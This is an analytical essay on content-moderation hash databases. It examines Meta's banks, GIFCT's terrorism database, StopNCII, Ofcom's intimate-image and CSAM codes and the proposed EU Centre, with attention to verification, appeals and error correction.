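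In June 2025, the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* asked for similar spike detection for symbols such as the Odal rune, an old letter that neo-Nazis use but other people use innocently. Meta had told the Board that it had never completed a systematic audit of two of its three lists of such symbols. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) replied that the company's existing system covers everything in its banks for dangerous organisations, including symbols. At the end of 2025, Meta was still considering what extra guidance to give the staff who add symbols to those banks.

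Meta refused to publish error rates because, it said, later steps in the process may catch a bank's mistakes, so figures for a single bank could mislead people. This is partly right, since a wrong entry may do little harm if the bank only sends posts to human reviewers. But it is a poor defence in the cartoon's case, because the later step also failed for the user who went to the Board. Meta could publish the rate of wrong entries together with the rate of wrong removals, so that readers could see how much the later steps correct.

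### The case for banking quickly

Some material spreads so fast that waiting for a careful decision before adding it would defeat the purpose, so Meta cannot always limit the harm from slow corrections by adding entries more slowly. After a gunman livestreamed an attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Meta added multiple versions of the video to a database so that its systems could find copies. Meta also banks some material before risky periods such as elections.

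Banks also spare moderators from watching further copies of a violent video.

Banks are also more consistent than human reviewers, who heard 215 appeals about identical copies of the cartoon and decided five of them wrongly. A bank treats every copy the same way, so a wrong entry produces the wrong result every time.

The Center for Democracy & Technology accepted that matching works fairly well for child abuse material, which is illegal almost everywhere whatever the reason for posting it. It objected to using the same method where context matters. A supporter of a terrorist group and a journalist may post the same photograph of an attack, and both copies will produce the same hash. The Center therefore wanted Meta to remove material automatically only if it breaks the company's rules in every context, and to have a person check the other matches.

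This seems right for old political cartoons, which nobody needs to remove within minutes. It is harder to apply to a video of an attack in progress, because Meta may have to delete news reports for a few hours to stop the other copies. A sensible compromise would be for entries like this to expire from the automatic bank after a few days unless someone confirms them.

The group also pointed out that Meta had restored more than 413,000 posts in early 2022 after a bug in its matching technology, and asked how so many items had got into the bank by mistake. But that figure is the number of restored posts, not the number of wrong entries in the bank. It is good evidence that matching can fail on a large scale, but it is little help in judging how carefully reviewers choose the entries.

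### How far appeals can be trusted

Appeals were especially informative in the cartoon's case. Suppose that appeals against a correct entry succeed one time in ten, independently of each other. The chance that the first five all succeed is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If Meta had a million correct entries and each attracted five appeals, a rule that flagged any entry whose first five appeals all succeeded would wrongly flag only about ten of them. The rule would probably have caught the cartoon within the first handful of appeals.

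The circuit breaker is also difficult to abuse. It counts only successful appeals, so a crowd that files thousands of appeals to get a correct entry suspended would still have to persuade Meta's reviewers.

The weakness is that many wrong removals produce no appeal. Suppose 2% of people appeal and all of them win. A wrong entry that removes 10,000 posts will produce about 200 successful appeals. One that removes 50 posts will produce one on average, with a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of none. Two hundred of these smaller entries would remove as many posts as the large one, but most of them would never reach a threshold of even three successful appeals. Knowing what share of people appealed over the cartoon would help outsiders judge how serious this problem is, but they can't calculate it because Meta kept the number of removals secret.

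Scans of old posts probably make the problem worse. The cartoon was a 16-month-old comment with three views, and its author happened to notice and care. Many people would not remember such a comment, and some will have stopped using their accounts.

Other people cannot appeal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says users can appeal "unless there are extreme safety concerns". It does not list the exceptions, but if they include child abuse material, there will be no appeals where a wrong entry can do the most harm.

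Even an appeal may not lead to a fresh judgement. Meta ranks appeals by factors such as the probability of a mistake and the severity of the penalty, and its systems close some without any review. If the company counts these closed appeals as unsuccessful, they lower the rate of successful appeals against an entry and may keep it below the level that triggers an alert. In January 2026 Meta was still assessing whether it could follow the Board's recommendation to stop reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions.

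The bank may also influence the reviewer. Meta's banks can provide guidance to people reviewing a banked picture, and the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that moderators who know about a match will be more likely to uphold the removal. That worry is reasonable, since the Dutch police reviewers agreed with their colleagues more often when they could see earlier votes. But this influence can't have had much effect in the cartoon's case, given how many appeals succeeded.

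A high rate of successful appeals is also ambiguous. If journalists keep winning appeals over footage of an attack, the entry may be correct and the automatic deletion the mistake. Meta should then keep the entry and send the matches to a person. The diagnostic tool that Meta described in 2022 distinguishes software errors from reviewers' errors, but staff would also need to recognise when a correct entry triggers the wrong action.

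Random samples of removed posts can include mistakes that nobody appealed. Meta now has staff label samples of removed posts to estimate its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Two people may label a post, with a third to break ties. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong.

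Those figures combine all kinds of enforcement, so they are little use for finding a bad entry. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals in late 2025, but doesn't specify whether the banks were involved. To find another bad entry like the cartoon, Meta would have to sample each bank's matches separately and include removals that nobody appealed. The sample would still miss most entries that remove only 50 posts, and finding those requires someone to go through the bank itself.

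## The shared terrorism hash database of the technology companies

The cartoon about the Colombian police was in Meta's own bank, so Meta could correct the mistake on its own. Technology companies also pool their hashes of terrorist material, and when one company adds a wrong entry, its competitors may act on it.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation, runs the shared database. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 to deal with groups such as the Islamic State that were exploiting their services. In its annual report for 2024, GIFCT (2025) said the database held about 2.3 million hashes, representing some 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 texts related to PDF documents.

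Each item therefore has between five and six hashes on average. GIFCT's *Insight* recommends combining different types of hash, which would explain some of the extra hashes. Slightly altered copies of the same picture probably account for much of the rest.

### Who belongs and who governs

GIFCT had 33 members at the end of 2024 and 44 by November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists seven that joined in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic. To join, a company must publicly prohibit terrorist activity, handle reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights.

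Members must complete an information-sharing agreement before they can use the database, and they must follow a code of conduct. GIFCT's report for 2024 lists 24 services that had connected to the database or were in the process of connecting, including Discord, Dropbox, X and Zoom. Some have the same owner, so the number of independent companies is smaller.

Companies hold all the seats on GIFCT's Operating Board. Meta chairs it in 2026, and the wider membership elected Discord and Twitch to their seats. By the 2024 report, X (formerly Twitter) was no longer on the board but was still listed as a database user. An Independent Advisory Committee, with people from governments, universities and civil society, advises on strategy. GIFCT is reorganising it into what it describes as a more flexible body.

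### What a member may add

To add an entry, a member hashes a file it found on its own service and sends the hash to the database, with labels that give the reason for including it. GIFCT never receives the file.

GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) gives three ways for content to qualify:

- A terrorist entity on the United Nations Security Council's consolidated sanctions list produced it.
- The perpetrator of an attack, or an accomplice, created it, and GIFCT responded to the attack at a level that allows members to share hashes.
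- It meets four behavioural conditions. It comes from a non-governmental group, it has an identifying mark such as a logo or slogan, the group's core ideology is hatred of a protected category of people, and the content itself calls for violence. It must also be an attacker's manifesto, a branded publication or a web address that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism has flagged.

At first the sanctions list was the only route into the database. *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism*, a GIFCT report, compares 82 official definitions and shows that governments disagree about what terrorism is, but the companies could all accept the list. Nearly all the early hashes therefore concerned al-Qaeda, the Taliban, the Islamic State or other groups that the UN had listed, according to GIFCT (2021). Manifestos by far-right attackers did not qualify. GIFCT added the incident route after a gunman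 livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. It added manifestos and web addresses in 2022, according to GIFCT (2022).

It is hard to tell how far the database still depends on the UN list, because GIFCT's report does not give the share of hashes that qualified by each route. Behavioural labels, which about 91% of hashes had at the end of 2024, describe what the content does rather than how it qualified. An Islamic State video that qualified through the UN list may also celebrate an attack, and so have a behavioural label.

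Of the hashes with behavioural labels, 76% (about 1.6 million) were for glorifying terrorist acts. Another 17% were for graphic violence, 5% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent threats. Glorification probably requires the most judgement, because a documentary and a propaganda video can use the same footage.

The rules have also changed, so some old entries may no longer qualify. The 2022 rules refer to the UN's consolidated list, while the report for 2024 refers to the narrower list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. The UN keeps its Taliban sanctions on a separate list. The Taliban have also governed Afghanistan since 2021, so it is doubtful whether they still count as a non-governmental group. A Taliban video hashed in 2018 may qualify under one document but not the other, which would be an example of drift.

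### What happens after an attack

GIFCT revised its incident procedure in 2025. The level that now opens the database to an attacker's footage is called a Perpetrator Content Incident. GIFCT activated one after an attack in Kuching, Malaysia, and GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) gives the sequence, in US Eastern time:

1. GIFCT and its members were already exchanging information about the violence, in case it met the criteria.
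2. At 8:46 a.m. on 21 October GIFCT activated the incident and alerted every member.
3. Members could then share hashes of images and videos of the attack that the perpetrator had produced.
4. GIFCT informed the Malaysian government and the Independent Advisory Committee.
5. Each member looked for the material on its own service and reviewed it under its own rules.
6. At 3:54 p.m. the next day GIFCT closed the incident, having considered how much time had passed and how often people were still trying to upload new versions.

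In those 31 hours, members added about 826 visually distinct items, or one every two and a quarter minutes. One attacker is unlikely to have produced 826 different pictures and videos, so most of the items were presumably edited copies and still frames. Members can keep adding hashes after an incident closes.

These responses have become more frequent. GIFCT activated its incident procedure 7 times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, and it reported a record number in 2026. Some activations only share information. Four of the seven in 2024 opened the database to new hashes. The September incident, which concerned an attack in Banga, in the Philippines, stayed open for about three days (GIFCT, *Incident Response*, 2026).

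At the end of 2024, about 13% of all hashes, or roughly 300,000, had an incident label. The numbers in the last column are estimates based on GIFCT's rounded totals.

| Attack | Share of incident-labelled hashes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Udaipur, India, 2022 | 40% | 121,000 |
| Christchurch, New Zealand, 2019 | 31% | 92,000 |
| Buffalo, United States, 2022 | 16% | 47,000 |
| Halle, Germany, 2019 | 11% | 33,000 |
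| Seven other attacks | 2% | 7,000 |

The Udaipur hashes come from the attackers' video showing the killing of one person. GIFCT does not explain why they outnumber the hashes from Christchurch. Perhaps more altered copies were circulating, or perhaps one member hashed every variant it could find. A count of hashes by contributor would help distinguish these explanations, but the report does not include one.

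### Who checks an entry

Neither the 2022 rules nor the report for 2024 describes a general process for anyone other than the submitting member to review an entry. GIFCT could not easily carry out such a review, because it does not store the source material. Manifestos and branded publications are a partial exception, because GIFCT selected them with the help of outside experts. But the database held only about 200 text items, so this check can have covered only a small part of it.

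Some submitters may be careful. Meta says two reviewers must agree before a picture enters its own banks for dangerous organisations. But GIFCT's published labels don't include the number of reviewers, so another member may be unable to tell whether two specialists or one moderator approved an entry.

Tech Against Terrorism runs its separate hash list differently. It keeps an archive of the source material, which contained 53,990 files when the organization described the system, and uses both people and software to classify the files. If a platform questions a hash, staff can check the original file.

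Even the company that added a hash to GIFCT's database may be unable to check later whether it belongs there. Each member deletes the original content when its own retention period ends, to comply with privacy law. GIFCT gives this as one reason a member may choose to remove a hash. If the member leaves the hash in place, nobody can check the decision to add it until another copy of the content turns up.

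### Objections and removals

A member can record its disagreement with an entry's label or with its inclusion in the database. GIFCT and the other participating members can see this feedback and consider it when deciding how to handle a match. The member that submitted the hash may then review and remove it. GIFCT doesn't describe any procedure for overruling a submitter that refuses to remove a hash, or for an ordinary user or researcher to object.

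Members rarely use the feedback system. By the end of 2024, about 2% of hashes had any feedback, and the vast majority of that feedback was agreement. This is weak evidence that the other 98% are right, because members may never have rechecked most of them.

A company also gains little from recording an objection. If its reviewer sees that a match is harmless, the company can leave the post up, and an objection would mainly help other members.

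Suppose, as an invented example, that one member submits a harmless news photograph and 20 others each review a match to it. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of recognising the mistake, independently of the others. If reviewers who notice the mistake record an objection 1% of the time, the chance of at least one recorded objection is 1 − 0.992²⁰, or about 15%. If they do so 10% of the time, it is about 81%. GIFCT could therefore make the database considerably more reliable by getting members to pass on the mistakes their reviewers already notice.

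Members may remove a hash because they find that it doesn't fit the rules, because they receive feedback, or because they decide that a group has changed how it uses the content. They removed enough hashes in 2024 that the total fell slightly, even though the number of distinct items rose by 38,000. GIFCT did not publish the number of removals or the share that corrected mistakes.

The report describes removal only from the shared database. It doesn't mention any duty for other members to delete copies they have already downloaded or to reconsider posts they have already taken down. A member that regularly synchronises its copy will presumably lose the entry at the next update, though any copy in its own image bank may remain.

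### Speed and outside scrutiny

The companies' case for the database is strongest in the hours after an attack. People who want to spread the footage move from one service to another, and a small company may take a long time to find a video that a large one has already identified. In GIFCT's report, Twitch credits the rapid exchange of information with helping it act faster.

GIFCT also stresses that adding a hash does not automatically remove anything from another member's service. Each company decides under its own rules whether to delete a matching post, send it to a reviewer or leave it alone.

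Civil liberties groups object that one company's judgement can still spread to many others, and that nobody outside the membership can inspect the entries. They also worry that the database could flag news reports and evidence of war crimes, because GIFCT's rules largely cover material that attackers and violent groups produce, which journalists and human rights investigators also use.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether companies look at a match before they act on it. Because each company decides what a match means, it can choose in advance to delete every one. Meta's software removed the Colombian cartoon without human review, and a platform with few moderators has even more reason to automate. GIFCT says that after the Kuching attack members reviewed copies that people had shared "in a range of contexts", so at least some do look. It does not say how many members review their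 matches, or what share of matches they leave up.

Without those figures, it is difficult to assess the claim that every member judges for itself. The rules leave the decision to each member, but members may exercise much less independent judgment when they handle actual posts.

The report for 2024 also leaves out how many matches the database produces and how many entries each member contributed. Without the contribution counts, readers can't tell whether a few large companies supplied most of the entries. If they did, the database's apparent consensus would largely reflect those companies' policies.

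An independent audit would help, but it would be harder to arrange than the one Concentrix did for NCMEC. Concentrix's moderators could view every file in one building. An auditor of GIFCT's database would have to visit the members one by one and would find that some had already deleted the files.

GIFCT could accept hashes immediately during an attack and still get a second opinion afterwards, because another member that finds a match has a copy of the picture and can judge it. GIFCT could mark each hash as provisional until a second member confirms it, which would also get the check done before the submitter's copy disappears. Members could still delete provisional matches during an emergency, but they would know that only one company had approved the hashes.

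### The 2021 human rights assessment

In 2021 GIFCT commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to assess its effect on human rights. Many of the people BSR consulted thought the database's narrow scope reflected a wider bias in counter-terrorism, where too much attention went to Islamist material and too little to white supremacists. BSR saw the review of the inclusion rules as a chance to correct this.

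GIFCT widened the rules to admit manifestos and branded publications from groups not on the UN list. The incident route also brings in far-right material. The Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo attacks, all by white supremacists, account for about 57% of the incident-labelled hashes. But that is only about 7% of the whole database, and GIFCT's report does not break down the rest by ideology, so outsiders can't tell how much of the imbalance remains.

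GIFCT's change made the database less one-sided, but it also made individual entries harder to verify. Anyone can look up whether the UN has listed a group, whereas deciding whether hatred is a group's "core" ideology takes judgement. The tradeoff seems reasonable, but it strengthens the case for a second review.

BSR also recommended a board that included more than the four founding companies. GIFCT changed its bylaws in the summer of 2024, and GIFCT's *2025* (2025) presents the election of Discord and Twitch to the board as putting the recommendation into practice, more than four years after BSR made it. The change gives other companies a say in how GIFCT works but gives no vote to civil society groups or to the users whose posts match an entry.

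GIFCT has continued to work with BSR, which reviewed the human rights commitments of 11 platforms in 2024 and helped train members in 2025. This work may well improve how companies treat matches, but it doesn't include checking the hashes.

Another review, in 2024, dealt with the database more directly. Researchers from START, an American consortium that studies terrorism, led a working group that included experts from six government and civil society organisations. The group recommended ways to improve transparency and accuracy, and GIFCT said it would implement recommendations throughout 2025.

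### Sharing suspicions about accounts

The Tech Coalition, the industry group behind the video-hashing project with NCMEC, runs a different kind of exchange called Lantern, which deals with child sexual exploitation. Companies use it to share signals about accounts, web addresses and patterns of behaviour. If one service bans someone for trying to groom children, another can look for the same person among its own users.

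The Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* counts more than 2 million signals by the end of 2025, which supported over 350,000 enforcement actions. In 2025 alone, companies acted against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 pieces of content and 17,778 web addresses. The Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* adds that 5,000 of that year's signals concerned AI, 17 times as many as in 2024.

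Lantern can reveal offenders whom a hash list would miss, because someone who grooms children may never upload a known picture. But a wrong signal can do more harm than a wrong hash. A company that finds a hash match can look at the file. A signal about an account is an accusation against a person, and the evidence may be messages on another company's service, in which case the company receiving the signal has to find its own evidence or trust the other company's judgement.

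The accusation can also become outdated. Hackers take over accounts, and an email address or username may pass to someone else. A company that receives an old signal therefore needs to know when the conduct took place and whether the company that sent it has since reversed its decision.

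## British and European rules for hash databases, and images submitted by victims

GIFCT never receives the files behind its hashes, but someone at the company that submits a hash has presumably looked at the file. StopNCII is a British service for adults whose intimate pictures someone has shared, or is threatening to share, without their consent. It accepts hashes directly from the public, so it has less evidence of what each file shows. Its staff never see the picture, and the companies that receive the hash see the picture only if a copy turns up on their own services.

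Ofcom now recommends that many platforms use a database of this kind. By contrast, the European Union has been negotiating a law on child abuse material under which national authorities would examine each picture before a public agency computes its hash.

### Hashes made on the victim's own device

StopNCII's operator is SWGfL, a British charity. The process has four steps:

1. A person selects a picture on their own phone or computer.
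2. Software on that device computes the hash.
3. The device sends the hash to StopNCII and keeps the picture.
4. Participating companies receive the hash and compare it with what their users upload.

According to Ofcom, people can submit both real photographs and deepfakes made with AI, even before anyone has shared them.

The design spares victims from showing the picture to another stranger, and it leaves StopNCII with no archive of intimate pictures for a hacker to steal or an employee to misuse. The protection isn't quite complete, because some perceptual hashes reveal a rough likeness of the original. Many victims would probably not use the service if they had to upload the picture. There are many victims, with reports to the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline rising from 1,685 in 2019 to 22,264 in 2024.

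As a result, StopNCII cannot check whether its entries are correct. It has to trust that each picture is intimate, that the person who submitted it is the person shown, and that this person has not agreed to its being shared.

Even a curator who could see the picture could settle only the first of these, because an adult performer's commercial photograph and a stolen private one may look much the same. Child abuse material is different because it is illegal whether or not anyone consented.

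Some false submissions will be accidents, such as a distressed person choosing the wrong file. Others may come from people who regret a picture they agreed to publish. Someone could also deliberately submit a lawful photograph that embarrasses them, hoping platforms will remove it.

A curator would normally guard against this by recording who contributed each entry. That is awkward here because the contributors are private people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A curator could still record which hashes arrived together, without asking for a name. If one turned out to be false, staff would then know which others to check.

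### What Ofcom recommends for intimate images

Measure ICU C14, which took effect on 30 September 2026, covers these databases. It applies to publicly shared pictures and videos on services that are at high risk of intimate image abuse and that are mainly pornographic, have more than 700,000 monthly UK users, or store and share files. It also applies to large services at medium risk. A parallel measure in the *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* covers large general search engines.

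Platforms do not have to follow the code. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) explains that a company may use other measures if it can show that these meet its duties under the Online Safety Act. But a company that follows the code counts as having met those duties, and courts must take relevant parts of the code into account, so most companies have a strong reason to follow it.

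Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) sets out the measure:

| Clause | What the platform should do |
|---|---|
| C14.3 | Use perceptual matching, or cryptographic matching for videos if its hashes allow nothing else |
| C14.4 | Review the first match with an unverified hash |
| C14.5 | Remove other matches swiftly if it has enough confidence in the technology, and otherwise review them |
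| C14.6 | Have people check an appropriate proportion of matches |
| C14.7 | Scan existing material within a reasonable time, and new material before users can see it or as soon as practicable afterwards |
| C14.9 | Use a set of hashes that is large, regularly updated and secure |
| C14.10 | Try to get missing hashes of abuse added to every database it uses |
| C14.11–12 | Try to get a hash removed once it has determined that the hash is wrong |
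| C14.13–15 | Balance false matches against missed ones, review performance at least every six months and keep a written record |

A hash is verified if, by the time it entered the database, someone had determined that it came from intimate image abuse, and unverified otherwise. Ofcom does not specify who must decide or how many people must agree, so a hash counts as verified whether the decision came from one careful specialist or one hurried moderator.

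The definition also covers only the moment of upload. Read literally, it leaves a hash unverified even after ten platforms have found that matching content shows real abuse, unless someone submits the hash again. A curator who counted those later findings would give platforms more useful information than the legal label does.

Under the first-match rule in C14.4, when a platform first finds a match with an unverified hash, it should treat the match as a reason for suspicion and review the picture before deciding whether it is illegal. This review provides the check that was missing earlier, when there was no picture to look at. If the platform uses perceptual matching and changes its settings, the next match counts as a first match again. This makes sense because a looser threshold matches similar pictures that the old one excluded.

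A nudity classifier could do this review instead of a person. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) says a platform may need human review for a first match if it does not use automated technology to determine whether the picture is intimate. A classifier would probably recognise a photograph of a chessboard as harmless, but it can't tell whether a naked adult agreed to publication.

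A verified hash gets no such review. A platform that trusts its technology can delete the first match automatically, so an error by whoever verified the hash may go unnoticed until a user complains.

The database itself should contain hashes of "a significant number of original items", so a curator can't make a small collection look large by hashing many altered copies of the same pictures. It should also be updated proactively and protected from unauthorised access and interference. If it contains verified hashes, it also needs protection from "exploitation", perhaps because a curator who verifies pictures may keep copies that staff could misuse.

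Every six months, the platform reviews how well the matching performs, including the share of matches that are false. It doesn't have to re-examine the entries. A wrong entry that matches thousands of harmless posts should show up in the figures, but one that matches twice a year will not. The platform must record how it balanced precision (the share of matches that are right) against recall (the share of abuse that it finds), what information it considered and what it did after each review. The code does not require it to publish this record.

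Ofcom has started to enforce the measure. By late October it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed adult services, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were putting StopNCII's system in place. Several others had blocked British visitors, which does not give people in Britain a working check on those sites.

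### Stricter conditions for child abuse material

Ofcom had already written rules for databases of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and they require far more of the curator. Its *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025) contains measure C9, on hashes of CSAM, and measure C10, on lists of web addresses where CSAM appears. Both have been in force since March 2025.

| | CSAM hashes (C9) | CSAM web addresses (C10) | Intimate images (C14) |
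|---|---|---|---|
| Curator's expertise | Needed for at least one source | Needed | No condition |
| Check before an entry goes in | Yes, so far as possible | Yes, so far as possible | None |
| Correcting errors | Curator reviews suspected mistakes | Curator regularly reviews the list | Platform asks for removal |
| Security | Curator and platform each protect their copies | Curator and platform each protect their copies | Platform ensures that the set is secure |

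Under C9, a platform must get hashes from at least one source with expertise in identifying CSAM. That source must try to ensure material is correctly identified before adding its hash to the database. It must also review suspected mistakes, update the database regularly and guard it against misuse by its own staff. NCMEC's practice of reviewing each file at least three times fits this model. StopNCII could not follow it, because it has no picture to assess before adding a hash or to re-examine after a complaint.

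The CSAM rules also apply to in-house banks. A platform may add hashes based on its own moderators' decisions, but it must check the material before adding them and review any suspected errors, much as an outside curator would. C14 has no equivalent rule for a platform's own bank of intimate images.

C10 deals with drift more directly than either of the other measures. A web page can change while its address stays the same, so the curator must regularly review the addresses and remove any that no longer lead to CSAM. For hashes, C9 calls for a review only when somebody suspects a mistake. This is mostly reasonable because the file behind a hash never changes, although the law that applies to it may.

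C9 also requires platforms to record how many child abuse matches people reviewed, what proportion of all matches that was, and how many proved false. Platforms must consider the importance of not sending false reports to the National Crime Agency. C14 asks platforms to consider the rate of false matches but does not separately require these statistics.

None of the three measures requires a provenance record for each entry. A curator can satisfy C9 with good review procedures and still be unable to say, five years later, who approved a particular hash or why.

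### One lawful photograph on two platforms

An invented case shows how the rules would work. A local politician dislikes a newspaper photograph of herself at a protest. The photograph is lawful and shows nothing intimate, but she submits its hash to StopNCII as if the picture were private, and two platforms download the hash.

On Monday a user of the first platform posts a compressed, captioned copy. Its perceptual hash differs from the entry in 12 of 256 positions, and the platform treats up to 30 differences as a match. This is the platform's first match with an unverified hash, so a moderator reviews the image, sees a woman at a protest and leaves the post up.

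It might seem obvious that the platform should now have the hash removed. But the moderator has seen only the uploaded picture, not the one behind the hash, and several explanations fit a difference of 12 positions:

- The hash came from the newspaper photograph, so the entry is wrong.
- It came from an intimate picture, and the user posted a version with the body covered up.
- It came from another picture taken seconds earlier or later, with the same person and background but without clothes.
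- It came from an unrelated picture that happens to have a similar pattern of light and dark.

The entry is correct in the last three cases, and deleting it would leave a victim unprotected. In C14.12, Ofcom therefore allows a platform that has viewed only a perceptual match to conclude that the hash is wrong if it reasonably believes that the two hashes match *exactly*.

On Tuesday another user uploads the newspaper's original file, and its hash is identical to the entry. A moderator again finds the photograph lawful, and the platform should now take reasonable steps to get the hash removed. To do this, it needs software that reports the distance between two hashes. A simple "match" would not be enough. (An identical cryptographic hash would be stronger evidence still.)

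The platform may also rely on having seen the picture that produced the hash, or on any other reasonable belief that the entry is wrong. If the politician admitted what she had done, for instance, nobody would need to wait for an exact match.

When a platform asks StopNCII to remove a hash, StopNCII can't check the request, just as it couldn't check the hash when it arrived. It can believe the platform, ask the person who submitted the hash, or wait for a second platform to agree. Waiting seems best, provided that StopNCII marks the hash as disputed in the meantime. Abusers have an interest in getting correct hashes removed, so one platform's mistake should not be enough to remove a hash.

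More copies may appear on the first platform between Monday's review and the removal. They are no longer first matches, so C14.5 applies, and the platform may delete them automatically if it is confident enough in the results of its matching technology. The technology's overall results could be excellent even though the platform's moderators already know that this hash has flagged a harmless photograph. Ofcom does not explicitly tell platforms to keep reviewing later matches with a hash whose first match was lawful, though a sensible platform would.

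The second platform finds its first copy on Wednesday. If StopNCII has removed the hash and the platform has updated its list, nothing happens. If its list is a week old, it has to review the photograph from scratch, because C14 doesn't require the first platform to tell the second what it found. If the second platform's reviewer gets it wrong, later copies may be removed automatically, and the users who posted them will have to appeal.

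Reviewing only the first match saves a great deal of work, but it makes the results much more extreme. If users post the photograph 1,000 times on one platform and a reviewer misjudges it 5% of the time, reviewing every copy takes 1,000 decisions and wrongly removes about 50 posts. If the platform reviews the first copy and treats all the others the same way, it makes one decision, and the expected number of wrong removals is still 50. But there is a 95% chance that it removes nothing and a 5% chance that it removes all 1,000 posts.

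In that unlucky case, a burst of successful appeals should reveal the mistake, but it may not if the staff who hear appeals have no way to question the entry, as the Colombian cartoon shows.

### The objection to unverified images

Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, opposed this part of the plan during Ofcom's consultation. The group's *Ofcom File Scanning* (2025) argued that the intimate image database does not verify images and that this creates a high risk of abuse. About 50 organisations and individuals commented on the measure, and according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, some feared that unverified hashes would lead platforms to flag lawful pictures.

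In *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), Ofcom says it wants platforms to use a database "equivalent to or better than" StopNCII, so a database of unverified hashes is now the industry benchmark.

Ofcom responds to the objection by making platforms responsible for the safeguards. Besides the review of first matches, its guidance says that a platform using unverified hashes will probably need people to check a larger share of matches, unless it has other technology to verify them. The platform should consider how a mistake would harm the user, including through lost access to the service and lost income, and how quickly it could reverse the decision. It should also do more quality checks when results differ from what it expected. Those checks should include some pictures that the system did not flag, to find out what it is missing.

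Open Rights Group is right about the database, but its claim of a high risk is harder to assess because neither its briefing nor Ofcom's guidance gives a count of false submissions. Ofcom's answer is fairly convincing for plainly innocent pictures, such as the politician's, because the person who submits the hash gains little if the first reviewer leaves the photograph up.

The answer is much weaker for lawful pornography. A reviewer can confirm that a matched picture of a naked adult is intimate, but the only evidence about consent may be the submission itself. Most reviewers would probably remove the picture, which is often the right choice given the harm to a real victim. But this leaves adult performers exposed to false claims from former partners, competitors or people who disapprove of their work, and they may lose income when a picture is removed.

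Ofcom's enforcement programme concentrates on two sectors, one of which is adult sites, so this problem will arise often if false claims are at all common. A site that keeps its performers' identity documents and signed consent could check a match against those records, which would be better evidence than a second look at the picture.

Verifying every submission would solve part of the problem, but victims would have to upload their pictures, and fewer would come forward. A voluntary check might work better. Victims willing to show the picture to a trained helpline worker could get a verified hash, and others could continue to submit unverified ones. Ofcom's definitions already allow a database to contain both.

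### The codes now before Parliament

On 16 November 2026 the government laid a larger package of codes before Parliament. It amends four existing codes and adds a new one (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026, *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice*). None of it is in force yet. Either House can object during a 40-day scrutiny period, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, according to the minister (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). They are expected to take effect in February 2027 (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

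Two of the changes extend Ofcom's recommendation of hash matching to illegal terrorist material, and to known CSAM on pornography sites where users upload content. The government's press release, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), describes the pornography sites as being forced to use the technology, but these are again recommendations that a company can meet in another way.

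Measure C9 already applies to some pornography sites, because it covers any service at high risk of CSAM that has more than 700,000 monthly UK users. Naming pornography sites separately presumably brings in smaller ones. These sites may have few moderators, so they will depend more on whoever curates their hash list.

In its 2025 consultation, Ofcom proposed that the terrorism measure cover large services at medium or high risk and file-sharing services at high risk. Platforms that adopt the measure will need a source of hashes, and GIFCT's database is an obvious candidate. But GIFCT's members add material under its own inclusion rules, which do not follow British criminal law. A match is a good reason to look at a post, but it doesn't establish that the post is illegal in Britain.

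GIFCT would also struggle to meet conditions like those in C9, because it has no files to re-examine when somebody suspects a mistake. Tech Against Terrorism could meet them more easily because it has an archive.

The package makes wrong entries in child abuse databases more harmful. Martin reports that platforms would have to permanently ban any adult they find sharing CSAM. There would be exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images, because someone might send the material to harass the recipient. These exceptions would help in cases like the Discord servers where criminals planted illegal files, but they would not help a user whose lawful picture matches a wrong entry. That user needs the platform to look at the picture before it closes the account.

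Besides hash lists, the new code recommends technology that can detect previously unidentified CSAM, though only in content that users share publicly. According to Martin, Ofcom dropped a similar plan for fraud, saying that it was highly confident in such tools only for detecting CSAM images. Ofcom intends to consult in spring 2027 on using such technology against more kinds of harm.

### The proposed EU Centre

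In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that would create an EU Centre, a public agency that would keep databases of "indicators" for companies to use. The indicators for known material would mainly be hashes and web addresses. Other databases would help companies detect new abuse images and attempts to groom children.

Under the Commission's text, each member state would appoint a Coordinating Authority. Either that authority, a court, or another independent public body would have to identify the material as child sexual abuse after a "diligent assessment". The Coordinating Authority would then send the material to the Centre, which would compute the hashes. Companies and members of the public could not add entries directly.

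This is almost the reverse of StopNCII. A public official would have examined every picture before its hash reached a company, so all the hashes would be verified in the British sense. But the EU regulation concerns children, and police and courts can examine images of their abuse without anyone's consent. An adult victim who wants nobody to see a picture could not use a system like this.

Unlike the British measures, the Commission's proposal would also require the Centre to keep records of the submissions it receives, and of how it turned them into indicators, for as long as those indicators remain in its databases. If a hash proved wrong, staff could trace it to the national authority that had sent the material.

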